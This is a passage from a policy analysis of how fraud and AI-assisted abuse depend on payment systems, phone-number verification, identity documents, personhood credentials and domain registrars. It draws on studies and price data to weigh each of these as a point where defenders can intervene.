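Changing banks is also expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and the seller can lose all of it when the account closes. At any time, the bank holds 9 to 18 days' worth of revenue. A shop that sells $3 million a month would lose $0.9 million to $1.8 million, plus the sales it misses while it looks for a new bank.

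Unlike most other costs of restarting a campaign, this part of the redeployment cost *F* grows with the business. A domain costs a dollar whatever the shop's size, but if AI doubles a shop's sales, it also doubles the money the bank is holding. A complaint costs the defender little more than the price of a test purchase, a few tens of dollars.

Sellers responded mainly by making test purchases harder. Fourteen drug sellers phoned customers to check their orders, and some asked for scans of a driving licence or a prescription. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others disguised what they were selling. In 2010 almost 90% of the drug transactions had the correct category code, but in the last two months of the study nearly 70% had a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.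 Two others stopped selling the complaining company's products.

As a result, the sellers lost customers or were exposed to new penalties. Some also tried Western Union, bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently with little success. People who want to buy cheap pills with a credit card are often not motivated enough to learn how to buy Bitcoin.

### PayPal and the booters

In 2014 most booters, sites that sell attacks to knock websites offline, took card payments through PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal. The company froze the accounts it confirmed, so the operators lost whatever money was in them.

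The study followed 23 booters. Their PayPal accounts lasted about eight days on average before the reports began and about three days afterwards. Customers couldn't pay by PayPal 63% of the time, up from 20%. Seven of the 23 booters closed. Most of the others added Bitcoin or another way to pay, but many also kept opening new PayPal accounts and losing money in them, which suggests that Bitcoin brought in far fewer customers.

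The study had no comparison group, and booters often close for other reasons, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures. It also didn't test whether attacks fell. The industry was evidently still operating when the FBI made its seizures in December 2022, although by then difficulty paying was one reason customers didn't come back.

*Stress Testing the Booters* distinguishes payments from ordinary consumers to criminals, which are fairly easy to disrupt, from payments between criminals, which are harder. A teenager with a parent's credit card may give up when a site accepts only Bitcoin, but a professional fraudster already has a cryptocurrency wallet.

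### Why stolen passwords sell cheaply

A phisher doesn't sell anything, so there is no merchant account to close. The phisher has to get money out of a victim's bank account without the bank taking it back. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that this is much harder than stealing the password.

Suppose an attacker has the login of an American bank customer and sends $100 from that account to a money mule. The mule keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the customer notices, the bank has to refund the $100, and it takes that amount back from the mule's account. The customer and the bank have then lost nothing, the attacker has $90, and the mule has lost $90. If the mule can't pay, the mule's bank takes the loss. So the attacker needs the mule to turn a payment that banks can reverse into one that they can't.

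Each mule lasts only until the first victim complains, and a mule who receives too much money may keep it or alert the bank. The number of accounts that attackers can empty is therefore

emptied accounts = the smaller of *L* and *M* × *k*

where *L* is the number of stolen logins, *M* the number of mules and *k* the number of accounts that each mule can help empty before getting caught. Say there are 1,000 logins and 50 mules who each last for four accounts. The attackers can empty 200. If AI makes phishing so cheap that they steal 10,000 logins, they can still empty only 200, and 9,800 logins go to waste instead of 800. But a bank that halves the number of stolen logins from 1,000 to 500 hasn't prevented any thefts either.

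This would explain why logins sold for only about 5% of the money in the account. It also fits attackers' choice of targets. In 2007, PayPal was the target of 40% of phishing sites, while the four largest American investment firms, which managed trillions of dollars, together drew less than 1% of attacks. PayPal is designed for sending money to strangers, but such a transfer is unusual for a retirement account. Florêncio and Herley made this case again in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

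AI could loosen the limit in other ways. A chatbot can write the job advert and friendly messages needed to recruit a mule, and keep up the conversation needed to stop the mule from running off with the money. So *M* may well rise. But the mule still needs a bank account, and software can't raise *k* much if the bank is monitoring transfers, because a faster stream of them is easier to notice.

The theory is weaker for today's largest scams, because the victim makes the payment. In an investment scam, people buy cryptocurrency and send it to what they think is a trading site. No bank can reverse that transfer, so the scammer doesn't need a mule to make it final. But the scammer still needs somebody to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

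### The guarantee markets

Many scammers find launderers on guarantee markets, which are mostly Chinese-language groups on the messaging app Telegram. Vendors there sell money laundering, stolen data and deepfake software, and the market's operator holds the buyer's payment until the vendor delivers. Criminals can't sue each other, so this escrow service makes trade between strangers possible.

The first very large market was Huione Guarantee, which handled $31 billion before Telegram closed it in May 2025. The same group's payment business received at least another $103 billion, according to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Huione had prepared for trouble by buying 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, but Tudou later stopped operating too (The Hacker News, 2026). Many customers moved to a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, whose daily inflows nearly doubled between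 May and December 2025, according to the tracing company TRM Labs (Infosecurity Magazine).

Estimates of Xinbi's total turnover range from $24 billion (Elliptic) to more than $36 billion (TRM). Shibu's *Xinbi emerges as a $17.9B hub for illicit crypto flows despite crackdowns* gives another TRM figure, $17.9 billion since mid-2025, which is about $39 million a day even over 15 months. Huione Guarantee's $31 billion is about $21 million a day if it ran for four years. Elliptic and TRM count differently, and turnover isn't the same as victims' losses, but these figures give no sign that closing Huione shrank the trade.

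In September 2026 the United States acted against Xinbi with sanctions, a warrant for its Telegram channels and the seizure of $52.8 million from 52 wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). That is less than a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover, at $39 million a day. The $12 million taken from two wallets in which Xinbi collected payments from vendors may do more damage, because customers have little reason to use an escrow service that can't keep its own money safe. Tom Robinson of Elliptic expects Xinbi to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make that very difficult.

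Its more than 4,600 vendors can also leave without it. Tajin Group, which sells phishing and laundering services, worked on a market called Dabai Guarantee until April 2026 and moved to Xinbi around May, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). Apparently nobody forced it to move. A market takes years to build a reputation, but a vendor can join an existing market in weeks, so closing markets one at a time mostly moves vendors around. Telegram hosts nearly all of these markets and could close them together, but Robinson complained in January that it had stopped acting after Huione.

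Large cryptocurrency exchanges are another place to intervene, because much of the money becomes ordinary currency there. In May 2025 the US Treasury labelled Huione a primary money-laundering concern, which would normally end a bank's dealings with a customer. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that Huione kept transacting with major exchanges after that. Binance, one of the exchanges, replied that it investigates users who deal with Huione.

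### Freezing the money

Xinbi's customers paid in USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency that keeps a fixed value) worth one dollar. Scammers like USDT because its value doesn't swing like Bitcoin's, but Tether, the company that issues it, cooperates with the police and can freeze the coins at any address.

A freeze can cover a large sum. In June 2025 the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* sought about $225 million in USDT, which the government linked to more than 430 suspected victims. That averages over $500,000 each, so either these victims had lost unusually large sums or investigators had not yet identified most of the victims. The FBI has since reported far larger seizures from its campaign against scam centres.

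Freezing has the same timing problem as removing a phishing page. Suppose launderers hold USDT for three days before exchanging it. If a victim reports the theft on the first day and the freeze takes two days, Tether freezes the money in time. If the victim of a romance scam realises what happened after a month, the launderers have already exchanged the original payment, and investigators can only hope to find a wallet where the gang keeps its savings. Unlike a takedown, a successful freeze takes away income the attacker has already earned.

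Xinbi responded to the freeze by announcing a move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Professional criminals will probably make this switch more easily than the booters' customers switched to Bitcoin. They will still have to convert USDD into something more widely accepted, which costs money and gives an exchange another chance to stop them.

Ransomware gangs take cryptocurrency too, and their income has fallen even though a determined victim can nearly always find a way to pay. Chainalysis, another tracing company, estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Gangs claimed about 50% more victims on their websites in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures are right, they earned nearly 40% less per claimed victim.

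Gangs exaggerate their lists of victims, and tracing companies tend to revise recent totals upwards as they identify more wallets. Still, the most likely explanation is that more victims refused to pay, because they had working backups or no longer believed a gang's promise to delete stolen files. Such refusals lower *v*, the value of a successful attack, without anybody blocking a payment.

### Nudify services

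The "nudifier" sites that San Francisco has been suing sell users credits to make fake nude images, nearly always of women or girls. Because their customers are ordinary consumers, these sites should be as easy to hurt by cutting off payments as the booters are.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of these sites in July 2025. Together they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might have earned up to $36 million a year, or at most about 16 cents per visitor and $420,000 per site. Most visitors evidently pay nothing. Many of those who do pay probably act on impulse, so the sites could easily lose them if paying became a nuisance.

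Sites have taken cards, PayPal and cryptocurrency, and some hide what the card payment is for. In 2024 the Guardian traced payments for ClothOff, one of the best-known services, to Texture Oasis, a London-registered firm that supposedly sold products for architects. The software seller with the car rental agency used the same trick, and in both cases anyone who makes a test purchase can see the name on the card statement and report it.

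The sites also depended on large technology companies. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85, and that 54 let users log in with a Google account. A site that loses Google's login can add its own in an afternoon, particularly with an AI coding tool, so the loss is unlikely to stop it from operating. It may still lose some users, because registering with an email address and a password takes longer than one click, and some people would rather not give such a site their email address. Losing Amazon or Cloudflare means moving to another host, which takes the operator longer than replacing a login but rarely closes the site permanently.

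Payment pressure should reduce the number of casual customers, including schoolchildren who make fake nudes of classmates, but it doesn't affect people who run open-weight image models at home for free.

### Making banks pay for fraud

Banks are best placed to notice mule accounts, but for a long time British banks had little financial reason to look for them. When customers were tricked into sending a transfer themselves (authorised push payment fraud), they bore most of the loss. A voluntary code from 2019 led many banks to refund some victims, but the bank that received the money rarely contributed much.

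Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five working days. Unless the customer was vulnerable, firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half of the refund.

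Splitting the losses weakens the sending bank's incentive to check transfers, but it gives the receiving bank a strong reason to close mule accounts. Suppose an extra check on risky transfers costs £2 each, one such transfer in 1,000 is a £5,000 fraud, and the check stops half of the frauds. The check is worth doing, because it saves an average of £2.50 per transfer. A sending bank that bears all the losses would introduce it, but one that bears half saves only £1.25 and wouldn't. For the receiving bank, a mule account that takes in £20,000 before anybody notices now costs £10,000, where it used to cost almost nothing. If mules are the bottleneck, the receiving bank is the right one to put under pressure.

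Most victims get their money back. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that firms refunded 88% of the money lost in claims covered by the rules during the first nine months. The rules' effect on fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £257.5 million in authorised push payment losses in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, though the number of cases fell 8%. Perhaps banks stopped many small frauds while scammers concentrated on larger ones. Losses might also have risen further without the rules.

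The rules leave a gap for scammers because they don't cover a customer who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it to the scammer from there. Refunds could also make people less careful or tempt them to invent a fraud. Florêncio and Herley considered false claims against American banks, whose customers could in theory send money to a secret second account and claim it back. They argued that this rarely works because the bank can trace the transfer. But a false claim would be harder to disprove if the customer had sent cryptocurrency to an accomplice abroad.

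In Singapore and Australia, whether a company must compensate a scam victim depends on whether it met its duties. Under Singapore's framework, in force since December 2024, a bank pays for a phishing loss if it neglected a listed duty, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't filter scam texts properly, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover victims who knowingly sent money to a scammer, which would exclude most romance and investment scams.

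Australia's law of February 2025 puts duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with fines of up to A$50 million, but doesn't guarantee refunds. Its main advantage is that it covers the social networks where many scams begin, which pay nothing under the British rules. But a company that has met every listed duty has no financial reason to try anything else, while a British bank saves on refunds with any method that works. Because AI-assisted fraud changes so quickly, the British approach to banks seems better, and it would be better still if platforms had to share the cost of refunds.

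### Lawful sellers and attackers who don't want money

Banks can't easily tell a criminal shop from a legal one in a disreputable trade, so they tend to charge both more. McCoy and colleagues report that an ordinary shop might pay its payment provider under 2% of sales, while one in a high-risk category, such as online pharmacy or pornography, might pay 10% or more. On sales of $100,000 a month, a legal business in a high-risk category might therefore pay $10,000 or more instead of under $2,000, and its bank may also hold back $30,000 to $60,000 of its money.

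Some legitimate sellers lose service altogether. In July 2025, after a campaign against games that depict sexual violence, payment companies pressured the game shops Steam and itch.io. Steam removed a number of titles, and itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that nobody had complained about. The developers had no court to appeal to, because a private company had made the decision. A few companies handle most payments, which makes payments a good place to block crime but also gives those companies this power over everybody else.

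Wrongly closing a merchant's account is harder to correct than wrongly filtering an email, which just sits in a junk folder. A shop that can't take cards may go bankrupt while its appeal is pending. Test purchases are a much better basis for closing an account than a guess from the merchant's category, because they show what the shop sells. But they are slower, and sellers have learned to obstruct them.

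Payment controls don't stop attackers who aren't seeking money, such as stalkers and spies, but they can still affect the people who supply such attackers for profit. These suppliers include the owners of nudify sites and of booters, the attack-for-hire services a teenager might use to knock a rival offline.

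## Phone numbers, identity documents and proof of personhood

Before a scammer can message strangers on a platform, the platform usually asks for some form of identification. Most platforms text a code to a phone number and ask the new user to type it in. Some services require a photo of a passport or driving licence, and researchers have proposed a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a person.

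An identity requirement raises the redeployment cost *F*, because a banned attacker needs another identity before starting again. It can also cap the number of attempts. If a platform allows each person *k* accounts, and each account sends *n* messages before the platform closes it for good, then

maximum number of messages = people × *k* × *n*

If each person can have only one account and each account can send only 100 messages, an attacker needs 10,000 people to send a million messages, however much money the attacker has. But this limit works only if the platform can recognise a banned person who returns. Phone numbers don't make that possible because anyone can get another one, so phone checks work mainly by making accounts cost money.

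### What an account adds to the cost of a message

Let *A* be the price of one verification, *s* the share of verifications that produce a working account, and *n* the number of messages the account sends in its lifetime. Then

account cost per message = *A* / (*s* × *n*)

The best source of prices is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification text on a customer's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table's figures apply only if every verification works.

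| Country of the number | Price | Per message, if banned after 10 | Per message, if banned after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 49 cents | 4.9 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 32 cents | 3.2 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 2.6 cents | 0.26 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |

Many of the verifications sold don't work. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one big seller but over 90% with another. At the average American price, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second, unless the sellers refund failures. If each account sends 100 messages, that is 1.2 or 0.3 cents per message. The AI-written text of a tailored email costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents, so the account can cost more than the text.

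A platform can reduce *n* by banning accounts sooner, even though it can't change the price of a SIM card. Banning accounts after ten messages instead of 100 raises the attacker's cost as much as a tenfold increase in the price of phone numbers. Platforms seem to have plenty of room to do this. In a 2024 test by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, X removed 50% of the fake accounts that the testers had identified. The centre's *Social Media Manipulation 2024* describes this as good progress.

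Neither method will deter the most profitable scams. In December 2025 an American number for WhatsApp cost about $3, according to The Jerusalem Post. If one stranger in 10,000 loses $118,500, the average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints, each conversation is worth almost $12 before other costs. The scammer can then afford a new WhatsApp account for every conversation, though somebody advertising a dubious diet pill can't.

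### How the Cambridge index works

The sellers in the index either run SIM farms, racks of equipment holding thousands of SIM cards, or buy virtual numbers from companies that supply them to businesses. A customer picks a platform and a country, and the seller passes on the verification code the platform sends.

The Cambridge team found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten, using four at a time to calculate prices. Every day a program collects the price and number of verifications available for each combination of country and platform, across more than 500 platforms. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the averages give more weight to combinations with more stock. A country can therefore look cheap partly because its sellers hold a lot of stock for undemanding platforms. The index also records advertised prices and stock, not actual sales.

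Prices averaged 8 cents worldwide for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, suggests that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly. WhatsApp says it also screens users by technical signals and behavior.

Much of the gap between the two sellers' success rates comes from the type of number. A virtual number often carries data showing which company issued it, so a platform can refuse it. A physical SIM from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's. If a platform accepts any number, attackers can use disposable ones for free, because some websites publish the texts sent to them. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that these sites went from receiving thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions, and that nearly 80%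 of the messages in its data contained a one-time code.

Google has shown that a platform can push the price of phone-verified accounts back up. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, reported that these accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones. But Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, found that prices for verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% while criminals were using free internet phone numbers. Prices recovered after Google penalised the carriers that criminals abused most.

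### Before elections

The Cambridge team also compared verification prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification with a local number rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Prices on Facebook, Instagram and the other platforms showed no link to the elections.

This is probably because WhatsApp and Telegram users can see the country code of whoever writes to them, so a propagandist needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election and few people will notice. The price rises suggest extra demand, but we can't tell from them who was buying, and ordinary campaign spam could also raise prices.

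A 15% price rise would cost a propagandist very little. It would add about 15 cents to a $1.02 verification, or about $1,500 for 10,000 WhatsApp accounts.

### Whether SIM rules cause the differences

In the index, fake accounts have high prices in Japan, which requires proof of residence, and Australia, which requires photo ID. But SIM cards also cost more in these countries, so the comparison can't separate the effect of strict rules from that of card prices.

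Türkiye is a better test, because its SIM cards are cheap but registering one is complicated and ties the number to a passport. Verifications there are still relatively expensive, according to Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers as of September 2025, though sellers in Russia went on offering numbers from other countries.

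Malaysia requires proof of identity for every SIM and has limited people to five prepaid cards since 2017, yet a Malaysian verification averaged only 40 cents on 23 December 2025. Sellers had over 1.7 million in stock.

The limit of five cards is less restrictive than it looks, because one SIM can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. If each card served 100 platforms, 17,000 cards would cover the whole stock, and 3,400 people could legally register that many. The government planned to allow citizens two cards per phone company, which would come to 24 cards each across 12 companies.

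The platform seems to affect the price of a verification at least as much as a country's SIM rules do. Japanese verifications cost 49 times as much as British ones on average. Within Malaysia, where the same rules apply to every number, a WhatsApp verification cost $1.42, 142 times as much as a Discord one at $0.01. Some of that difference reflects demand, but a regulator who wants to make fake accounts expensive should look at the platforms' checks before rewriting the rules for SIM cards.

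SIM registration can also fail when the number belongs to an honest person. In 2022 Trend Micro investigated a verification service that relied on infected Android phones. The phones' owners may well have shown identification when they bought their SIMs, but the service could still use their numbers.

### Raids and Britain's ban

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a network that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They arrested seven people and seized 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active cards, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechNadu's *Europol Dismantles Major SIM Box Cybercrime-as-a-Service Network, Five Arrested* adds that police also seized hundreds of thousands of other cards and that the service had helped create over 49 million accounts.

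Investigators linked the network to about 3,200 frauds in Austria and Latvia, with losses totalling about €4.9 million (Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*). That is only ten cents per account, roughly the price of a cheap verification. It is much more likely that most of the harm happened elsewhere or never came to the investigators' attention than that customers made so little from the accounts they bought.

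The raids don't seem to have caused a lasting shortage. Two months later, an American number for X cost 8 cents, compared with a worldwide average of 10 cents during the study year. This is a rough comparison between one country and the whole world, and the seized service wasn't one of the four services in the study. But if customers had struggled to replace it, its competitors' prices should have risen.

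Britain has gone further and banned SIM farms. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and the ban took effect six months later. It covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards, according to ISPreview's *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (2026). The Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business* explains that supplying or owning one is now a crime unless the person has a good reason or has carried out adequate checks. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine.

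The ban is too recent for its effect on prices to be clear. Researchers could use the index to measure that effect by comparing British prices with those of similar countries before and after October 2026. Even if the ban doubled the average British price, a verification would cost 20 cents, still less than an American one. People can also run British SIM cards from racks abroad. The Stack reports a related doubt about the ban, that many scam calls probably start outside Britain.

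The ban may be more useful for making arrests. The phone company VodafoneThree recently used its own network data to locate SIM farms and told the authorities. This led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details, according to Total Telecom's *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (2026). Before the ban, police had to connect a farm to fraud, but now its owner also has to explain why it exists.

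Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, is also putting pressure on suppliers. In July 2026 it told networks to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send and to check the businesses that send bulk messages (Mobile News, *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*). The text limit reduces *n* directly. In October, Ofcom fined the phone company Tismi £437,500 for failing to stop scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*).

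### Several accounts on one number

A platform may think it charges an attacker one phone number per account when the attacker is using each number several times. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how far this lowers the price. If a SIM card costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and every account also needs *c* dollars' worth of other things, such as an email address, then

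cost per account = *K*/*m* + *c*

They apply this to Google prices from 2013–14. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents, attackers used a number for at least five accounts, and *c* was about half a cent. Each account therefore cost 9 cents. Buying a separate code for each account would have cost 14.6 cents per code, so a platform that assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6. With the cheapest SIM cards, at 14 cents, the factor was 4.3.

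The paper compares ways to close this gap for an attacker who uses the 42-cent cards to open 60 accounts. Raising the price of a SIM by a cent costs the attacker only 12 cents, because 60 accounts need 12 cards. Raising the price of a single code by a cent costs the attacker nothing, but honest users who buy codes pay more. Limiting each number to three accounts adds $3.36 to the attacker's $5.38 bill. The limit doesn't affect anybody with one account, though it does inconvenience a family that shares a phone.

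Platforms already limit how many accounts can share a phone number, but not consistently. In tests for *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), Google accepted a phone number for two accounts and Amazon for one, while Facebook accepted an email address instead. Google's *Verify your account* confirms that a limit exists but doesn't specify it.

A limit on one platform doesn't stop an attacker from using the same SIM on another. A $10 card that verifies accounts on 200 platforms costs five cents per account even if every platform allows only one. Maleki and colleagues leave reuse across platforms for future work, but it's central to the Cambridge sellers' business. The sellers recover the cost of a card on popular apps and profit from the rest. To stop them, platforms would have to tell each other which numbers they have seen, which raises privacy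 problems.

### Forged documents and faces

Many online passport checks ask only for a photo of the document and a selfie or short video. Because customers supply these themselves, they can fake them with software. This weakens a check that should be much stricter than asking for a phone number, since most people have only one passport.

Forgery was a business long before generative AI. A 2016 thesis discussed in *Analysing the digital transformation of the market for fake documents* found driving licences on 34 of 50 websites that sold counterfeits. AI makes forgery cheaper for anyone who needs only an image. Suppose a check rejects 95% of forgeries, so that an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one accepted. At $15 per forgery, an accepted identity costs $300, but if AI cuts the price to 10 cents, it costs $2, even though the check is just as accurate.

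Little good evidence shows how often AI forgeries succeed. *AI-driven disinformation* cites a fivefold rise in digital identity forgeries over two years and a Federal Reserve figure of $35 billion in losses from synthetic identity fraud in 2023. Neither figure shows AI's contribution. Synthetic identity fraud combines real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist, which criminals can do without a fake face. A rise in detected forgeries can also mean that companies are running more checks. OpenAI found that the scammers in Poipet used ChatGPT to forge documents. This shows that criminals want the forgeries, but not that any identity check accepted them.

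There is reason to worry about selfie checks even without better figures. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) urged standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks used on their own.

A passport's chip is much harder to forge than a picture of the passport. The chip holds the owner's details and photo with a digital signature from the issuing government. A phone can read the chip, and a company can check the signature against the government's public key. Changing one letter of the name makes the signature invalid, and an image generator can't produce a new one without the government's secret key. Many chips also allow a check that they are originals, not copies. Digital driving licences and identity wallets can use signatures in the same way.

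Digital signatures again limit how often attackers can repeat an attack, because they now need real documents instead of images. The company can also recognise a document it has already banned. However, an attacker can still present a stolen or borrowed passport, and may use AI to imitate the owner's face. People without a suitable phone or a document with a chip need another way to verify themselves, and attackers will try to use that too.

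An attacker can also buy an account after someone else has passed the check. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that offers TikTok accounts labelled as having passed real-name verification. Another site sells Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Checking identity only at registration does little to stop this trade, so a company should check again when an account suddenly changes device, country or behaviour.

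### Identity checks at AI companies

AI companies often rely on phone numbers too, and COTSI lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer verifications. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a stricter check for organisations that want to use its most advanced models through its programming interface. It asked for a government-issued ID and accepted each ID for only one organisation every 90 days.

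A rule like OpenAI's limits an ID to about four organisations a year. That would seriously hinder a reseller with 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic found, but would be a much smaller obstacle to an attacker who needs only one account. If a rented ID cost $50 and its account made 3,400 requests before a ban, the ID would add only about 1.5 cents per request. For the ID check to be effective, the provider also has to notice quickly when one customer is reselling access to many others.

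Like bans, ID checks matter most for models that are well ahead of the open-weight ones, which people can use without showing ID. Asking everyone for ID would also make a company hold passport details for millions of honest people, and a thief could steal them.

### Proving only that you are a person

Most platforms need to know whether a user already has an account, not the user's name. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which would let platforms check this without learning anything else about the user. The 32 authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft as well as academics and privacy specialists.

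An issuer, such as a government, would give each eligible person at most one credential. Its check would include an offline step, such as an in-person appointment, because an AI can't attend one. In one possible design, the person's phone generates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When the person joins a forum, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer has signed, without revealing the secret.

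The phone always produces the same pseudonym for the same forum, so the forum can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. A dating site would get a different pseudonym. Neither site could tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same person, even if both sites and the issuer compared records.

Proof of personhood would cap an attacker's accounts at the number of people they could recruit. A banned attacker who now spends 26 cents on another American phone number would have to find another person. AI can help persuade people to take part, but it can't increase the number of people who exist.

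People might rent out their credentials, though. Money mules already lend their bank accounts to strangers, at considerable risk to themselves. If somebody lends a credential for $20 and the platform bans the account after 100 messages, each message costs 20 cents, about 77 times as much as with an American phone number. Most spammers couldn't afford that, but an investment scammer easily could. The scammer would have more trouble finding enough lenders, because each one provides only one account per platform. A gang that loses 1,000 accounts a month would need 12,000 new lenders a year.

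Scam compounds wouldn't have to pay for credentials, since they could force trafficked workers to hand over theirs. A division of 300 people would provide 300 accounts on each platform. Workers who escaped would still be permanently banned from those platforms.

Theft creates a related problem because victims need replacement credentials with new pseudonyms, or they stay banned for what the thief did. But if issuers provide these, banned scammers will claim theft to get them too. Issuers could limit this abuse by allowing one replacement every few years, but some victims would have to wait.

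Wrongful bans would also do more harm under a strict limit of one account per person. Camille Hanson, whose business lost its Facebook and Instagram accounts, could at least try to register again, which such a limit would prevent. A platform that adopts personhood credentials therefore needs a much better appeals process than Meta seems to have.

Adler and colleagues discuss the real danger of excluding people. If 2% of a platform's ten million users couldn't get a credential, a strict requirement would lock out 200,000 of them. They would probably include many refugees, homeless people and others who already struggle to get documents. Several issuers would help, because someone without a tax number might qualify in another way. But a person who qualifies with five issuers could get five credentials, so the cap would rise to five accounts per person.

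Having several issuers would also limit the power of any one of them. The cryptography can stop a government from tracking what people do online, but a government that issues credentials could still refuse one to a dissident. Privacy also depends on platforms asking only for the credential, since a site that also requires a phone number and a credit card still knows who its users are. The paper argues that doing without these credentials may be worse, because a flood of AI accounts could push institutions towards systems that link people's legal identity to everything they do online. That seems plausible, given how readily services already ask for phone numbers.

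The same privacy protection helps some attackers. Because platforms can't match pseudonyms, a platform that bans a romance scammer can't use the credential to warn the others, and the scammer can start again on each of them. With hundreds of platforms available, a scammer could keep using one credential for a long time. Sharing bans between platforms would stop this, but it would require making people traceable from one site to another.

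A credential also doesn't prove that a person is operating the account. Its owner can let an AI agent run the account day and night, so platforms would still have to limit how much each account does. They could make the credential optional and let accounts without one contact, say, five strangers a day instead of 50. A scammer who wants to reach 10,000 strangers a day would then need 200 people with credentials or 2,000 accounts without them. Honest users who can't or won't get a credential could still use the platform.

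## Domain names, hosting and computing power

A phisher who has got past an identity check still needs a domain name and a server for the fake page. An attacker who wants to avoid the big AI companies also needs a processor to run a model on. Ordinary businesses supply most of these, directly or through resellers. They have millions of honest customers and earn a little on each sale, whoever the buyer is.

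### Where phishers buy their domains

Registrars sell domain names to the public. A registry runs each domain ending, such as .com or .top, and sets the wholesale price registrars pay. Phishing domains cluster at a few registrars and endings, and *INFERMAL* investigated why. ICANN, the organisation that oversees the domain name system, paid for the study.

The team collected 534,000 phishing links from three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. The links led to 108,000 domains, some of which hackers had taken over from legitimate owners. To exclude those, the team kept only domains less than 90 days old that a registrar or registry took offline within a month. That left about 28,000 domains that criminals had probably registered themselves. The team's statistics cover only the 14,474 domains, about half, for which it had price and service data.

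It then counted the phishing domains for 1,066 pairs of a registrar and an ending. The largest count was 1,807, for .top domains from the registrar NameSilo. A regression estimated how the count varies with each feature of a pair when the other features stay the same:

expected phishing domains = e^(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature, such as the size of the discount in dollars, and each *b* is its estimated coefficient. Because the terms add up in the exponent, raising a feature by one unit multiplies the count by e^*b*. The coefficient for discounts is 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount goes with 49% more phishing domains.

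| Feature | Associated difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Base price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Software can register domains or open accounts automatically | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Strict restrictions, such as proof of identity or a local address | 63% fewer |
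| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |
| Slower removal | almost no difference |

The figure for automated access means five times as many phishing domains.

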